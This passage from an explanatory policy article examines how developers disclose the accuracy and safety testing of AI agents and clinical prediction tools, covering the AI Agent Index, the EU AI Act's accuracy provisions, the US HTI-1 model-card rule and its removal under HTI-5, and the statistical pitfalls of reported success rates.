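The Agent Index covers 30 agents, which Staufer and colleagues chose from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to act with little supervision, handle varied tasks and work without much technical set-up, and had to be popular or come from a major company. The researchers left out agents built for a single field, such as bookkeeping. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, and a second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries and sent substantive comments on four agents.

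Only nine of the 30 agents in the index came with results on capability benchmarks, which tested coding or operating a computer through its screen. The index lists ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having their own system cards, although its case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two such agents. Developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents.

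The index has eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact. The table shows how many were empty.

| Kind of agent | Agents | Entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

An empty entry means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, but the developer may have tested the agent privately. A completed entry isn't necessarily reassuring. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, its tool for building business agents, but gives no methods or results. Staufer and colleagues tried some of the agents through accounts and demos but ran no tests of their own, so they couldn't check the success rates developers reported.

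The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do. This finding can be consistent with the nine out of 30 in the later edition, because the two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, and a developer can describe an agent's abilities at length without giving a success rate.

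For many business agents, the developer couldn't publish the figure the bookkeeper wants even if it were willing. HubSpot's customers build their own agents from templates, so HubSpot can't foresee every use. The customers can't inspect the underlying model either. Nine of the 30 agents also let the user choose among models from different companies. In practice, the customer has to assemble and test the finished agent before it has a success rate.

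The index covers some practical questions about handing over work. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, including Breeze, can act on their own but had no such documentation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or identify people from their faces at a distance, and AI with a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that matches a firm's invoices to its expenses isn't on the list.

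Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no minimum figure. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure its accuracy.

Article 13 also requires the provider to describe in those instructions the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", the provider must also report performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The instructions go to deployers, the organisations that use the system, so a hospital or bank would receive them but a patient or loan applicant might not.

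For a buyer, the most useful requirement may be that providers name the circumstances that affect accuracy. If the Act covered invoice agents, a provider that knew its agent often misread photographed documents would have to say so, and the bookkeeper could check how many of her own invoices are photographs.

Providers have more freedom with the main figure because Article 15 largely lets them choose the measure. A provider could truthfully report that its model classified 80% of hospital stays correctly even if the model missed most sepsis cases, as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which could limit this freedom. Neither article sets a minimum number of cases for a group figure.

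These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A US rule that lasted two years

The United States had a more detailed rule for health care. Most American hospitals use patient-record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required developers to publish information about the predictive tools they supplied with certified software, such as sepsis alerts. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, this would let clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate and valid.

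The HTI-1 rule listed 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The rule didn't require every developer to have outside test results. If there were none, the software could mark them as unavailable, so a hospital could at least see that they were missing.

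In December 2025, ONC proposed to stop requiring source attributes, which it also called model cards, as part of HTI-5, a wider cut in certification requirements. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adopted at the end of October 2026, ONC kept many of the certification criteria it had planned to remove. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule still removes all source-attribute requirements, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

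Developers may still publish the cards, and hospitals may still demand them by contract. Some tools also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but many tools inside patient-record software fall outside the agency's review of medical devices, according to Nonalgorithmic. A separate rule forbids discrimination. ONC may return to the subject in its next round of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

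### Whether anybody reads the cards

ONC's main reason for removing the cards was that people weren't using them. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, software developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The claim is believable, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little time to read about training data. But it is second-hand, and it comes from the companies that had to pay to produce the cards.

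It also concerns clinicians, who may not be the right readers to count. Nonalgorithmic argues that the cards' real readers are the committees that buy software and oversee its safety, and that some public comments on the proposal made this point. A purchasing committee that reads a card once and rejects a bad sepsis model can spare its nurses thousands of useless alerts, but a log of how often clinicians open the card would not capture that benefit. The bookkeeper, too, needs a record mainly when she is choosing an agent.

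A better study would follow purchasing decisions. When the rule ends, some hospitals will write the 31 attributes into their contracts and others won't. Researchers could compare how often each group rejects a tool, changes its alert threshold or switches it off. Hospitals that insist on the cards are probably more careful in other ways, so the comparison would also need their earlier records.

### Whether to make figures compulsory

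The first argument against a compulsory figure is its cost. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, and ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the rule would save 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer. Neither estimate shows how much model cards cost, because both cover many unrelated changes. The estimate of hours is also for the proposed rule, which would have removed 34 certification criteria instead of the 14 that ONC finally removed.

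Removing a rule can also shift work to other people. Legal 500 reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet the tools themselves. The American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. If a developer answers the same questions separately for 200 hospitals, the total work may well be greater than under the old rule. A large hospital can refuse to buy until it gets an answer, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power, and a building firm's bookkeeper has almost none.

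Another objection is that a required figure can look more precise than it is. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to ONC comparing the model cards to nutrition labels, and both do put comparable facts in a standard place. But a packaged food contains the same amount of salt wherever it is eaten, while a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients well in some hospitals and no better than chance in others.

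Group breakdowns, which the European rules may require, are especially easy to misread. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time for every type of customer, and its developer reports separate results for 20 types, with 50 cases each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 reported success rates will be about 81% on average. A reader who looks for the lowest rate will see a weakness that isn't there, and may avoid an agent that would have served her well. Printing 95% intervals beside the rates would help, but if the 20 intervals are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one misses its true value.

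These reasons support regulating how developers report a figure more than they support letting developers stay silent. In theory, developers don't need to be forced to disclose their records if buyers treat silence as bad news. The developer with the best record publishes it, the next best publishes to avoid looking like the rest, and so on until buyers can assume that anyone still silent has something to hide. But in the speed-dating experiments, people who heard no accuracy figure followed the model about as much as people who heard 60% or 70%. A developer whose agent is right 60% of the time would therefore gain little by disclosing it.

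Sellers' figures also can't replace a record of what happens after the purchase. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. If reviewers kept all the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong in all 22, because its developers may have set it to approve only clear cases and pass the rest to people. But the figures show how much the outcome depended on the reviewers, which no test of the AI alone would have shown. They became public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

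Developers who advertise a success rate could publish the details behind it with almost no extra work. A company that advertises 82% must already know when it ran the test, which version it used, and that the agent got, say, 41 of 50 invoices right. With those details, a buyer could calculate the 95% confidence interval (69% to 90%) and notice if the test was two versions old. Buyers can ask for this information even if no law requires developers to disclose it, and a seller who can't supply it probably shouldn't advertise the percentage.
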